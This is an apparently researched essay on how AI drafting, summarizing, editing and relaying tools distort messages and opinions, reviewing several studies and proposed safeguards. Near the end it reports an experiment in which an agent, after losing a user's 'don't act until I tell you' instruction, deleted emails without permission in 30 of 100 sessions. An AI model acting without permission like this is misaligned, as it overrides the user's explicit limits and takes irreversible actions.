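| Bold text on sweeteners | It was credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
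| Text on personal data | It presented several viewpoints fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Text on a campus speaker | It presented both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Mildly emotional post | It felt genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Intensely emotional post | It felt genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

The recall percentages come from the paper's text. Its table gives a different average for the original news story, apparently because someone copied the rating from the row below.

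Readers of the relayed news story answered four questions. Most knew how much the city would invest (78 percent) and how many residents supported the project (88 percent). Hardly anyone knew how many jobs it would create (2 percent) or which councilman had opposed it (1 percent). Calling this "recall" is a little misleading, because the low scores reflect facts missing from the story rather than AI writing being hard to remember.

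The readers rated the relayed story as less informative, so they had some sense of the loss, but they may not have known which facts were missing. Despite the lost details, support for the library project did not differ measurably between the two groups.

Readers of the texts on personal data and the campus speaker also noticed a problem, rating the relayed versions much less fair to the different sides even though they had never seen the originals. Readers of the relayed data text felt they understood the issue less well, at 3.39 compared with 4.71. With the campus speaker, average support for the invitation hardly changed, but readers were less confident in their own position and gave more weight to safety. When a balanced text becomes one-sided, it may therefore leave readers more doubtful rather than convert them to one side.

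Readers of the relayed emotional posts felt they understood the writers' feelings less well and felt less connected to them. They were also less inclined to offer support after reading the relayed version of the intense post (3.59 compared with 4.15). A colleague's plea for help could likewise draw less support, even if the relayed version kept all the facts.

#### Why the relayed science texts seemed more credible

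Readers rated credibility only for the two sweetener texts. They trusted both relayed versions more than the originals, found them more convincing, and thought the texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. The paper's abstract, however, describes higher credibility as a general effect of AI relaying.

Ghafouri and Ferrara see the result as a danger because they think relaying makes a text sound more authoritative while removing the substance a reader needs to judge it. But the relays had toned down the bold text's exaggerated claims, so readers may have been sensible to trust the more moderate version more.

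The cautious text is more worrying because its relayed version was more convincing (4.32 compared with 3.28), although the evidence for its claims was no stronger. People also became more willing to share it, but no more willing to use sweeteners themselves, so the extra credibility may have had little influence on what they would do.

Even here, the original may have been unusually easy to improve on. Ghafouri and Ferrara deliberately made it extremely hedged, and it can be tiresome to read that nearly every claim is "speculative" or "tentative". A better test would use a scientist's ordinary, careful paragraph and see whether readers still preferred the version without its caveats.

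#### From the relayed texts to an email summary

None of these results measures the effect of having AI both draft a message and summarize it. The readers saw the outcome of 100 relays, so it isn't surprising that they noticed a loss. One draft and one summary would usually do less damage, but that damage might be harder to notice.

Expectations also affect whether people notice that something is missing. People expect a news article to contain details and can find it thin when it doesn't, but they expect a summary under a subject line to be short. Priya's summary includes a day, a task and a deadline, so she has no particular reason to suspect that it is incomplete.

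The experiments also had no group that read a 50-word summary written by a person. Such a summary would have left out facts too, so its readers would presumably have done worse on the questions than readers of the full article. The comparison shows what people lose by reading the relayed version instead of the original, but not how much of that loss is specific to AI.

### How people repair misunderstandings

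In conversation, people usually check that they understand each other as they go, so they don't have to find misunderstandings by inspecting a finished text. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding. In their account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the other person has given evidence of understanding what the speaker said.

In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a man asks a woman a question about a car. She isn't sure what he said, so she checks by asking "have a car?" He confirms with "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Her answer gives him the information and also shows him that she understood the question. Clark and Brennan point out that without such evidence, a speaker can't know whether he has been understood.

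People can give evidence of what they have understood without deliberately confirming it. Schegloff's *Repair after Next Turn* describes how ordinary talk routinely provides this evidence, which lets people recognize a breakdown and repair it. Suppose Priya's manager had told her in the corridor about the review, and she had replied, "OK, I'll cancel my Thursday trip." The manager would have realized that she took the move as definite and could have said, "Don't cancel it yet," even if Priya hadn't suspected a problem.

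*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research that found people start such a repair about every 1.4 minutes in conversation. A process with frequent mistakes can still work well if it corrects them just as often.

Email made misunderstandings harder to fix long before AI. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan explains that checking understanding takes more time and effort when people aren't together, so they tend to confirm larger pieces at once. One reply may have to cover four paragraphs, and the sender can't assume that the recipient understood all of them.

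A reply helps more when it shows how the person understood the message. If Priya writes, "I'll send the slides on Wednesday so they're ready for Thursday's review", the manager can see both misunderstandings and correct them. The manager would see neither if she wrote "Thanks, will do" or tapped a suggested reply such as "Sounds good!", because these accept the message without showing what she thinks it says.

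AI could strengthen or weaken this step. If Priya types "ok" and her assistant expands it into a reply that restates the dates, the manager gets more evidence of understanding than "ok" would give. But the restatement reflects the AI's reading of the message, and Priya may not have checked it closely. The manager's own AI might then shorten the reply to "Priya confirms", which removes the dates again. Both people could believe they have confirmed everything and still misunderstand each other.

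### What each AI step takes away

Abbaschian reviews nine fields that study misunderstanding, from engineering to conversation analysis, and sorts their explanations into 11 mechanisms. Eight of the mechanisms mainly create a difference between what one person means and what the other understands. Two mainly make an existing difference worse, and one determines whether anyone detects and repairs it. The difference counts as a misunderstanding only if it affects what people do enough to matter. Priya's Wednesday deadline meets that standard, unlike a changed greeting.

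The paper illustrates the danger with an invented example. A head of state tells an AI assistant to write to the defense ministry but doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more serious reading. The ministry's assistant then treats the letter as an order when it could have been an inquiry. The minister reads a summary with no hedges and takes their absence as a sign of urgency. Each mistake is ordinary, but nobody has a chance to ask a question between the first and the last.

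The same reasoning can be applied to the AI tools in everyday messages. They take away different things that people would otherwise use to detect a problem:

| Role of the AI | What it can take away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The gap that would have prompted a question | The note gave no deadline, but the email does |
| Summarizing | The wording that showed how sure or how insistent the sender was | "Probably moving" becomes "moved" |
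| Relaying between two people | The chance to question the other person directly | Bob hears about Alice's trip to the cinema only from an agent |

A vague note can be safer than a clear email. If Priya had received her manager's two lines, she might have written back, "When do you need the slides?" The assistant added a deadline to the draft, so she had no reason to ask. It didn't point out the addition, so the manager had no warning that the note had been vague.

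A summary removes a different kind of clue. People infer a lot from wording, and they may also infer something from a missing hedge. A human assistant who writes "moved to Thursday" has usually checked that the move is settled. The minister in Abbaschian's scenario reads the AI's summary the same way, but the AI may have left out the hedge only to save space.

Summaries can also change what a sentence is meant to do. Abbaschian draws on speech-act theory, which separates the words someone says from the act they perform by saying them. "Can you do Thursday?" might be a question about someone's calendar or a polite instruction to turn up. One summary kept most of the topic but changed the act when it turned the request to Tom into a report that his office was checking the expense form.

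Politeness makes such acts harder to recognize. Brown and Levinson, whose work the paper also uses, proposed that the social risk of a request or refusal can be approximated by adding three things:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

Here *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is their difference in power, and *R* is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The larger the total, the more reason a speaker has to soften the wording. A drafting AI can often judge *R* from the instruction, but it may know nothing about *D* and *P*. If it writes to a close colleague as if to a distant superior, it may soften a refusal so much that the colleague doesn't recognize it as a refusal.

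When AI agents do all the relaying, people may have no way to question each other. Bob can ask Alice's agent what day she went to the cinema, but the agent may repeat its own mistake. People may also ask fewer questions. Abbaschian cites a 2016 study in which people were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding when they knew they were dealing with an artificial agent. This finding applies better to relaying agents than to email, where Priya still believes she is answering her manager.

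Abbaschian argues that misunderstandings arise as often as before, but that people now catch fewer of them. The paper combines earlier theories and findings and doesn't measure either rate. It leaves the buildup of errors over a whole chain for later work. The experiments on drafting and summarizing, however, suggest that AI also creates new misunderstandings. It probably prevents some too, by turning unreadable notes into clear messages.

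The emphasis on detection is still useful, because an AI that introduced errors at the same rate as people could do more harm if its errors were harder to catch. Email users can also clear up misunderstandings in most of the usual ways. Priya can open the full message, write back or call, but she may not do so if nothing in the summary gives her a reason to.

### What colleagues owe one another

If the text contains no warning, the recipient has to rely on the sender's care. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) studied what people expect of colleagues in this situation. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534 people. Of those surveyed, 732 rated the qualities they wanted in a human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities for an AI.

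The researchers use the term "AI work etiquette" for expectations about how people prepare work they have done with AI, share it, and take responsibility for it afterward. Survey participants disagreed about whether an AI should be responsible for the outcome of its work. An AI may not be able to answer for a mistake or repair the relationship, as a human colleague can.

Time saved by the sender can become extra work for the recipient. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38 percent had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves someone else to sort it out. Those workers estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. An email with an invented deadline can also create a little extra work, for example if Priya rearranges her Wednesday to meet it.

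Priya might be more willing to question the email's details if she knew that AI had written it. But senders have reasons not to disclose this. The research that Choudhuri and colleagues review shows that people who disclose using AI can lose their colleagues' trust and seem less competent. In one of the studies, workers didn't mention using AI because they assumed clients could tell, even though the clients wanted to be told.

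A general notice such as "written with AI" would also leave Priya guessing which parts to question, and the manager may not be able to tell her. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. If Priya asks a week later why the slides were due on Wednesday, the manager might believe they chose the day themselves and even defend it.

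The survey comes from a single company that sells drafting and summarizing tools and employs several of the researchers. Its employees probably use AI more than most people and may have clearer ideas about how to behave with it. The survey also records what people expect of one another rather than what they do. Physicians have a much stronger duty to check what they send to patients, but in the simulation described earlier, they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

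This kind of etiquette applies to work that one person gives another, so it covers the manager's draft but not the summary that Priya's own software produced. The manager could have checked every word of the email, removed the Wednesday deadline and kept "probably", but could not have stopped the software from leaving that word out of the summary.

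## How small shifts add up across many messages

Suppose a company emails 400 employees to ask whether it should close its smallest office. Most of them reply with an AI writing tool, and the managers read an AI summary of all the replies. A change that nobody would notice in one reply could affect the decision, because the managers act on the replies as a group.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

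Imagine that someone scores each reply for support from 0 to 100, and that AI editing typically shifts the score by about 10 points, up in some replies and down in others. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is

10 / √400 = 0.5 points

With 10,000 replies, the random error in the average would be about 0.1 points. Suppose that every edit also adds 2 points of support. The extra 2 points are hard to notice in a single reply, where random changes are around 10 points, but averaging doesn't reduce them, however many people reply. If the true average is 49 and the company will close the office at anything above 50, the edits raise the average to about 51 and the office closes.

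Errors with a common cause, such as a single popular model or several models trained on similar text, tend to go in the same direction. For example, models from three companies all shifted the student essays on self-driving cars in much the same direction.

Homogenization is a loss of variety, so it happens only if the differences between messages shrink, for example if furious and delighted replies both come out as mildly supportive. Messages can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. Homogenization can affect wording, content or opinion, and evidence of it in one is not evidence of it in the others.

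### Wording and cultural style

Texts can become more alike in wording and still make different points. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the writing became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses equations and simulations to study how variety in wording might change over time as writers adapt to their AI tools and developers update the tools using what the writers produce. In this analysis, a shared AI model can reduce variety to a low level, while personalized tools and writers' own preferences can preserve it. If that is right, the "non-personalized" drafting tool that Google turned on for Workspace users would reduce variety more than Apple's, which can imitate the user's usual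 style, though nobody appears to have compared the two.

A shared tool may also bring one culture's habits into another's writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indian and American participants wrote either unaided or with AI suggestions that appeared as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western writing patterns and raised the Americans' productivity more than the Indians'.

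That experiment used models that are now old. The 2026 study of Japanese and American emails used newer ones and suggests that AI tools pull writing toward their default style, which may often be Western. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, warns that AI help can hide signs of a writer's culture, region, emotion or identity. Colleagues may need those signs to tell a polite refusal from a real "maybe".

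### Do different companies' models produce the same content?

Using a mixture of different companies' assistants may not protect variety, because their models can give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The average semantic similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

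These scores are well above those for answers to unrelated prompts, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2, but some of that gap is expected because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers from the original study's data that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models.

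Some convergence remained. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61 percent of pairs did, even with a setting meant to increase variety, but those pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so they are weaker evidence that different companies' models agree.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so the figure doesn't show that models are less varied than people. The researchers also collected human answers in a small pilot but left out the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Jiang and colleagues now state that the unrelated answers in their paper are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

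In an earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people as well as to seven models from seven companies. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, calculated as 1 minus semantic similarity, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
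| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but the models tended to give the same original answers. On the first test, the gap in variety narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers compared only one-word answers, which removes most differences in phrasing. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the best score, raised their variety from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below people's.

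This is better evidence of shared content than the similarity scores in the metaphor study, although the models date from 2024 and the answers are lists of words and short phrases. It applies most directly to the parts of an email that the assistant has to make up, since the facts people type themselves will still differ. If ten colleagues ask their assistants to write an email saying they will miss a meeting, and none of them gives a reason, several of the emails may mention a "scheduling conflict", even if the colleagues use different products.

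### More confident, more extreme and more alike

Opinions are harder to study because a reader infers them from the whole text. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured what readers inferred. In the main study, 1,501 British adults gave their opinion on political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, which the participant could edit. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved.

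When writers used AI, they seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more extreme. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. The gap in confidence, for example, narrowed because writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. If the same happened in the office survey, someone with a vague hunch would sound almost as certain as someone who had studied the lease.

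Using different assistants would not have helped much. The three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of the 20 qualities measured on a 100-point scale, and no two models produced significant shifts in opposite directions. Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time.

If the closure has as many supporters as opponents and both seem 4.5 points more extreme, the two groups look further apart even though the average opinion stays the same. Managers might then expect a fight where a compromise was possible.

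The AI paragraphs also affected readers' opinions. In a later experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 people rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph. Paragraphs written with AI moved them 1.4 points further toward the writer's position than human ones did. All of these results come from drafts of political opinions, not work emails, and none of the drafts were summarized for the reader.

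### Edits to posts on 13 contested topics

A pull toward one side of an issue would also shift the average. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for such a pull in nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models either polished human-written posts from Twitter or turned single-sentence arguments into posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

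Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The bias is the score after editing minus the score before. In the main analysis, the researchers kept only edits that left the text on its original side, because a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their view.

Even with this restriction, edits by Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, tended to shift posts in favor of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The shifts toward both Clinton and Trump suggest that part of the effect comes from making posts sound more approving, whatever the subject. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although a few of their shifts were too small to distinguish from zero.

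The opinions that models gave when asked were only moderately correlated with the bias in their edits (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, for example, the models expressed a favorable opinion, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

The restriction leaves out the largest changes. The table shows how often the score crossed to the other side for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model.

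| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | Luna: against to in favor | Luna: in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | under 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 1% |
| Gun control | 32% | under 1% | 21% | 1% |
| Death penalty | under 1% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

One cause is lost sarcasm. A post mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model turned it into a sincere warning about Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

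Some apparent reversals may be scoring errors, since the software misjudged 18 percent of human posts on feminism. But random errors would not explain why nearly all the reversals on that topic went the same way. When Tsirtsis and colleagues included the reversals in the analysis, their conclusions about the direction of bias changed little. They did not test how many of these edits a real user would reject.

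### From one edit to a whole network

The edits to posts are measurements. To estimate their effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model in which AI changes opinions as they pass between people:

perceived opinion = *m* × real opinion + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

Here *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance between a person's opinion and *ν* that remains after the edit, so a smaller *m* means a stronger pull toward *ν*.

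People then update their opinions using a rule from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists introduced in 1990:

next opinion = *λ* × original opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average perceived opinion of the people they follow

The number *λ* stands for stubbornness. Someone with *λ* = 1 would never change their mind.

Suppose everyone in a group starts at 0.40, mildly against a proposal. The AI's neutral point is 0.70, *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.2. A post that expresses 0.40 comes across as

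0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.43

so a single edit shifts it by 0.03. After reading one another's posts, everyone moves to

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.424

They post again, the AI edits again, and everyone's opinion moves to about 0.441. The group's opinion keeps rising until it settles at 0.486. Without the AI, it would have stayed at 0.40, so the total shift is 0.086, almost three times the shift from a single edit.

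This works like the earlier equation for retelling, except that each person is also pulled back toward their original opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in the average is the one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *m* × (1 − *λ*))

In the example, the group moves 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, times as far as a single edit moves a post. With *λ* = 0.5, it would move only 0.91 times as far. Amplification therefore depends as much on how easily people change their minds as on the AI.

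The researchers then ran simulations on a copy of part of Twitter's network, with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves based on Gemma's actual edits. The simulation still mixes real data with assumptions:

| Part of the simulation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Who follows whom | Real Twitter data |
| How an edit changes a post's score | Gemma's edits of real texts |
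| Who uses the AI | A random group who use it for every post |
| Starting opinions and stubbornness | Random numbers from ranges the researchers chose |
| How people respond to posts | The averaging rule |

In the simulations, the average opinion shifted in the direction of the AI's bias, and networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. The amplification was largest in simulations about abortion in which 60 percent of users had the AI edit all their posts. The long-run shift in average opinion in those simulations was up to about nine times the average one-off shift from the edits.

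The ninefold figure is the maximum over many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, so it isn't a forecast for a typical network. It is also a ratio, so the shift itself can still be small. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favored the minority.

The simulation's most important assumption is that people keep moving toward the opinions they read. Röttger and colleagues found that readers move a little after one paragraph, but nobody has measured whether these changes build up across a real platform as the simulation assumes. LinkedIn has since discontinued its tool for improving posts, which was one of the paper's main examples.

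### What Grok adds when it explains a post

The last part of the study concerns the reader's side. X has an "Explain this post" button that provides background from the company's model, Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature using the instructions that X has published. They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each, with three bullet points per explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the 1,170 resulting claims by stance.

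For posts supporting abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10 percent opposed it. For anti-abortion posts, most claims agreed and 4 percent opposed. After accounting for repeated explanations of the same posts, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than one supporting abortion rights, with a credible interval of 9 to 38 points.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the imbalance in the explanations came from a one-sentence guideline that users don't normally see, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

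This result measures Grok's output, not its effect on readers. The posts date from 2016 and concern one topic, and the study did not check whether the claims were true. Grok's shift was in the opposite direction to that of the editing models, which moved posts in favor of abortion. When one AI edits a post and another explains it, their biases might therefore partly cancel or reinforce each other, but the study did not test the two steps together.

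### When AI suggestions mixed opposing groups

AI can also change who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) describes a study in which 711 Americans discussed political topics in small online chat groups. They talked for four three-minute rounds, and after each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore.

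The researchers compared two kinds of suggestions. "Individual" suggestions reinforced the participant's own position, even if it was divisive. "Relational" suggestions also took the other members' opinions into account, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

The segregation score is the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, on a scale from −1 to 1. With relational suggestions, the score fell by 0.135 over the session, a significant improvement over sessions without AI. Individual suggestions had no significant effect on the score, and the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than they did without AI.

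This happened without heavy use of the suggestions. In the relational sessions, 37 percent of messages came from the AI, and a quarter of participants never used its suggestions. A written reminder to acknowledge others and find common ground did not reduce segregation, but the researchers tested it months later, outside the original random assignment.

These results are compatible with the simulations because the two studies measure different things. A network can become better mixed while its average opinion drifts to one side. Only 6.4 percent of participants in the chat experiment changed their stance, so the groups became more diverse because people moved between them, not because they changed their minds. The simulations instead kept connections fixed and let opinions change.

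The low rate of changed opinions is still a reason to be cautious about the simulations. In the main ones, people had an average stubbornness of 0.3, so 70 percent of each new opinion came from what others posted. Twelve minutes of chat is far too short to rule out slower changes, but it showed no sign of influence that strong.

The instructions also differed. The relational suggestions followed a prompt designed to help people get along, while the editing models were told only to improve a post and keep its meaning. An email assistant that polishes one person's message is closer to the editing models.

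A model could keep equal amounts of both sides in a balanced report and still make an angry complaint sound like support, so the relay and editing results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Arguments for and against two political proposals survived 100 relays about equally well, but those texts contained both sides, and the researchers counted how much of each argument remained. The editing study used posts that took one side and measured how favorable they sounded afterward.

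## Ways to keep the meaning intact

People and software can protect a message's meaning before it is sent, in transit, when the recipient reads it, or in the reply. Researchers have tested hardly any of these safeguards on email, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and from AI systems that pass work to one another.

### Sending the note itself

The simplest safeguard is to skip the AI draft. *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Alpert, 2026) presents a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay, which suggests that anyone producing a long text from a short prompt consider sharing the prompt instead. If the manager had sent Priya the two-line prompt, she would have seen the "probably" and the priority of the cost slides, with no invented deadline. The prompt was only 20 words long, so there would also have been little to summarize.

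What a bare note lacks is mostly tone and context. A stranger may find it rude or may not understand its abbreviations. In the email game described earlier, AI rewriting helped people deliver difficult refusals. There appears to be no experiment comparing what recipients understand from a note with what they understand from the email an AI makes of it.

Alpert argues that every rewrite changes the meaning, including the emphasis. For plain facts the change can be very small, as in the relays that kept over 97 percent of a work brief. When engineers do use AI to draft, the policy requires them to stand behind every sentence, so "AI wrote that" is not an acceptable answer when someone questions a line. They may quote AI text that doesn't meet this standard if they label it clearly. Under this rule, the manager would have caught the Wednesday deadline only by reading the draft instead of skimming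 it.

### Fixing the parts that may not change

A drafting tool could instead let the sender lock some content units and write freely around them. In *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) propose a rule for choosing which units to lock. Exact numbers, negations, refusals, safety limits, and legal or medical facts go in a protected part that no model may reword. Background, style, and anything easy to predict can go in a part that a model compresses and later expands. Doubtful cases belong in the protected part, because protecting a trivial detail wastes only a little space, while losing a condition can make the message wrong. In the note to Priya, "not confirmed yet" would be protected because it is a negation.

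Their experiment tested something slightly different. They shortened five texts, such as a request for a travel plan, using six methods, and then a model that hadn't seen the originals listed the content units it could recover. The table shows four of the six methods.

| How the text was shortened | Tokens saved | Units recovered, weighted by importance | Share of the model's list that was correct |
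|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 19% | 96% | 97% |
| Compact labeled code | 39% | 87% | 93% |
| Dense abbreviations | 47% | 80% | 98% |
| Code with many emojis | 35% | 70% | 93% |

Dense abbreviations, such as "LIS/4d" for four days in Lisbon, led to omissions much more often than inventions. This may not hold for email assistants, which are expected to fill gaps, because the prompt told the model not to infer anything the abbreviated text didn't support. Trukhina and Vashkelis call the study a pilot. They wrote the five cases, the shortened versions and the answer key themselves, and used only one model to expand the shortened versions. The rule about what to protect is sensible, but the study did not test it because it compared formats rather than kinds of content.

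Other tools direct the sender's attention to what the AI added. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes InkSync, which highlights AI text that seems to contain new information and prompts the writer to verify it. In the manager's draft, InkSync should highlight "by the end of Wednesday". *PersonaMail* (2026) presents an email tool that divides a draft into functional units and links each to an intent the sender can edit. Either approach requires some attention from the sender, and people will soon learn to ignore a tool that highlights every pleasantry.

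### Predicting how a message will be misread

A sender's AI might also estimate the risk of a misunderstanding before it sends a message. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prospective Interpretation Risk* for models that give tasks to other models. They use the term for the probability that the receiver infers a different task from the one intended. For example, "Who designed this building?" asks for a name, so a model that answers with a profession has misread the task, while a model that names the wrong person has understood the task but got the answer wrong.

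Because nobody can directly observe how a model reads a question, the researchers separately asked five models to choose among the intended task, a similar one, and "none of these". On 6,629 test questions, error rates ranged from 1.7 percent for the best model to 10.7 percent for the worst. Most of the worst model's extra errors involved the last option in the list, which looks more like a weakness at multiple choice than a misreading.

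In a test with 1,579 questions, rewriting guided by the predicted risks cut these errors from 4.16 to 2.31 percent, while ordinary rewriting cut them to 3.85 percent. In 97 percent of the messages it changed, the system kept the question and added a line specifying the kind of answer needed. The share of answers that were actually wrong fell much less, from 59.3 to 58.3 percent.

Telling the system exactly which model would receive the message barely helped (2.30 percent). The paper's theory explains why. In this invented example, two models are equally likely to read the message:

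| Wording | Misread by model 1 | Misread by model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| B | 10% | 4% | 7% |

A sender who doesn't know which model will read the message should choose wording B, which has a 7 percent risk of being misread. A sender who can find out would use A for model 1 and B for model 2, with an average risk of 3 percent. Asking therefore lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, and the sender should ask if that reduction justifies the effort. If there were also a wording C that both models misread 2 percent of the time, the sender should always use C, and asking would not lower the risk. In the experiment, stating the wanted answer worked much like wording C.

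This reasoning also applies to human readers, but the study's error rates don't, because the receivers were fixed models answering factual questions and the outcome was a choice from a short list. Priya knows her manager, remembers last month's reviews, and can ask what an email means. She may also read the same sentence differently on a busy day. Stating what you want back probably helps human readers too, though the study provides no evidence of that. The study is closer to the situation of the recipient's AI, which is also a model, but summarizing an email is a different task from identifying what a question asks for.

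### Carrying a record with the message

The sender's meaning could also travel in a structured record, separate from the prose. The most ambitious version does away with the prose. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, describe LAAC, short for "LLM as a Communicator", as an alternative to inflating messages at one end and compressing them at the other. It has three AI agents:

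- An interview agent asks the sender for details and is supposed to ask about gaps instead of filling them.
- An extraction agent turns the interview into a structured record, which the sender can review and correct.
- A query agent answers the recipient's questions from that record alone.

The researchers built a version for academic papers, using Anthropic's Claude for all three agents, and proposed three measures. Capture fidelity measures which of the sender's points reach the record and which points the AI adds. Reproducibility measures whether the same interview produces the same record each time, and response integrity measures whether the answers stay within the record.

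In tests with five published papers, the record was about 85 to 90 percent accurate for abstracts and main contributions but only 60 to 70 percent for detailed methods and statistics. For example, an author's "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy". When the extraction agent processed one interview ten times at varied temperatures, a limitation the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten records. The query agent accurately answered 82 percent of the questions whose answers were in the record, but it made up answers to 31 percent of the rest.

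These figures are preliminary, and fifty questions divided among three kinds are too few to estimate a rate like 31 percent precisely. Still, this failure is the one that would matter to Priya. If she asked when the slides were due, the right answer would be that her manager hadn't said. An agent that answered "end of Wednesday" would repeat the original mistake, and its direct answer might sound more reliable than a line in an email. LAAC also requires the sender to do an interview, which is a lot to ask of someone who wanted to type two lines.

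#### A list of conditions beside the summary

A smaller record containing only the conditions could accompany an ordinary summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using long conversations that AI systems shorten so that they can keep working. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software condensed the conversation. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction reduced the number from 30 to 13, so an agent may not follow a condition even when it receives it.

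Across three kinds of conversation, the tested summarizers kept an average of only 17 percent of the conditions in users' messages. The researchers then had a small model copy any conditions from the user's messages into a list, which they attached to the summary. The list contained more than 90 percent of the conditions in every setting. In a test of whether a model followed the conditions, adding the list raised its score from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The extra step took at most 13 seconds for a conversation with hundreds of messages, so it would add very little time for one email.

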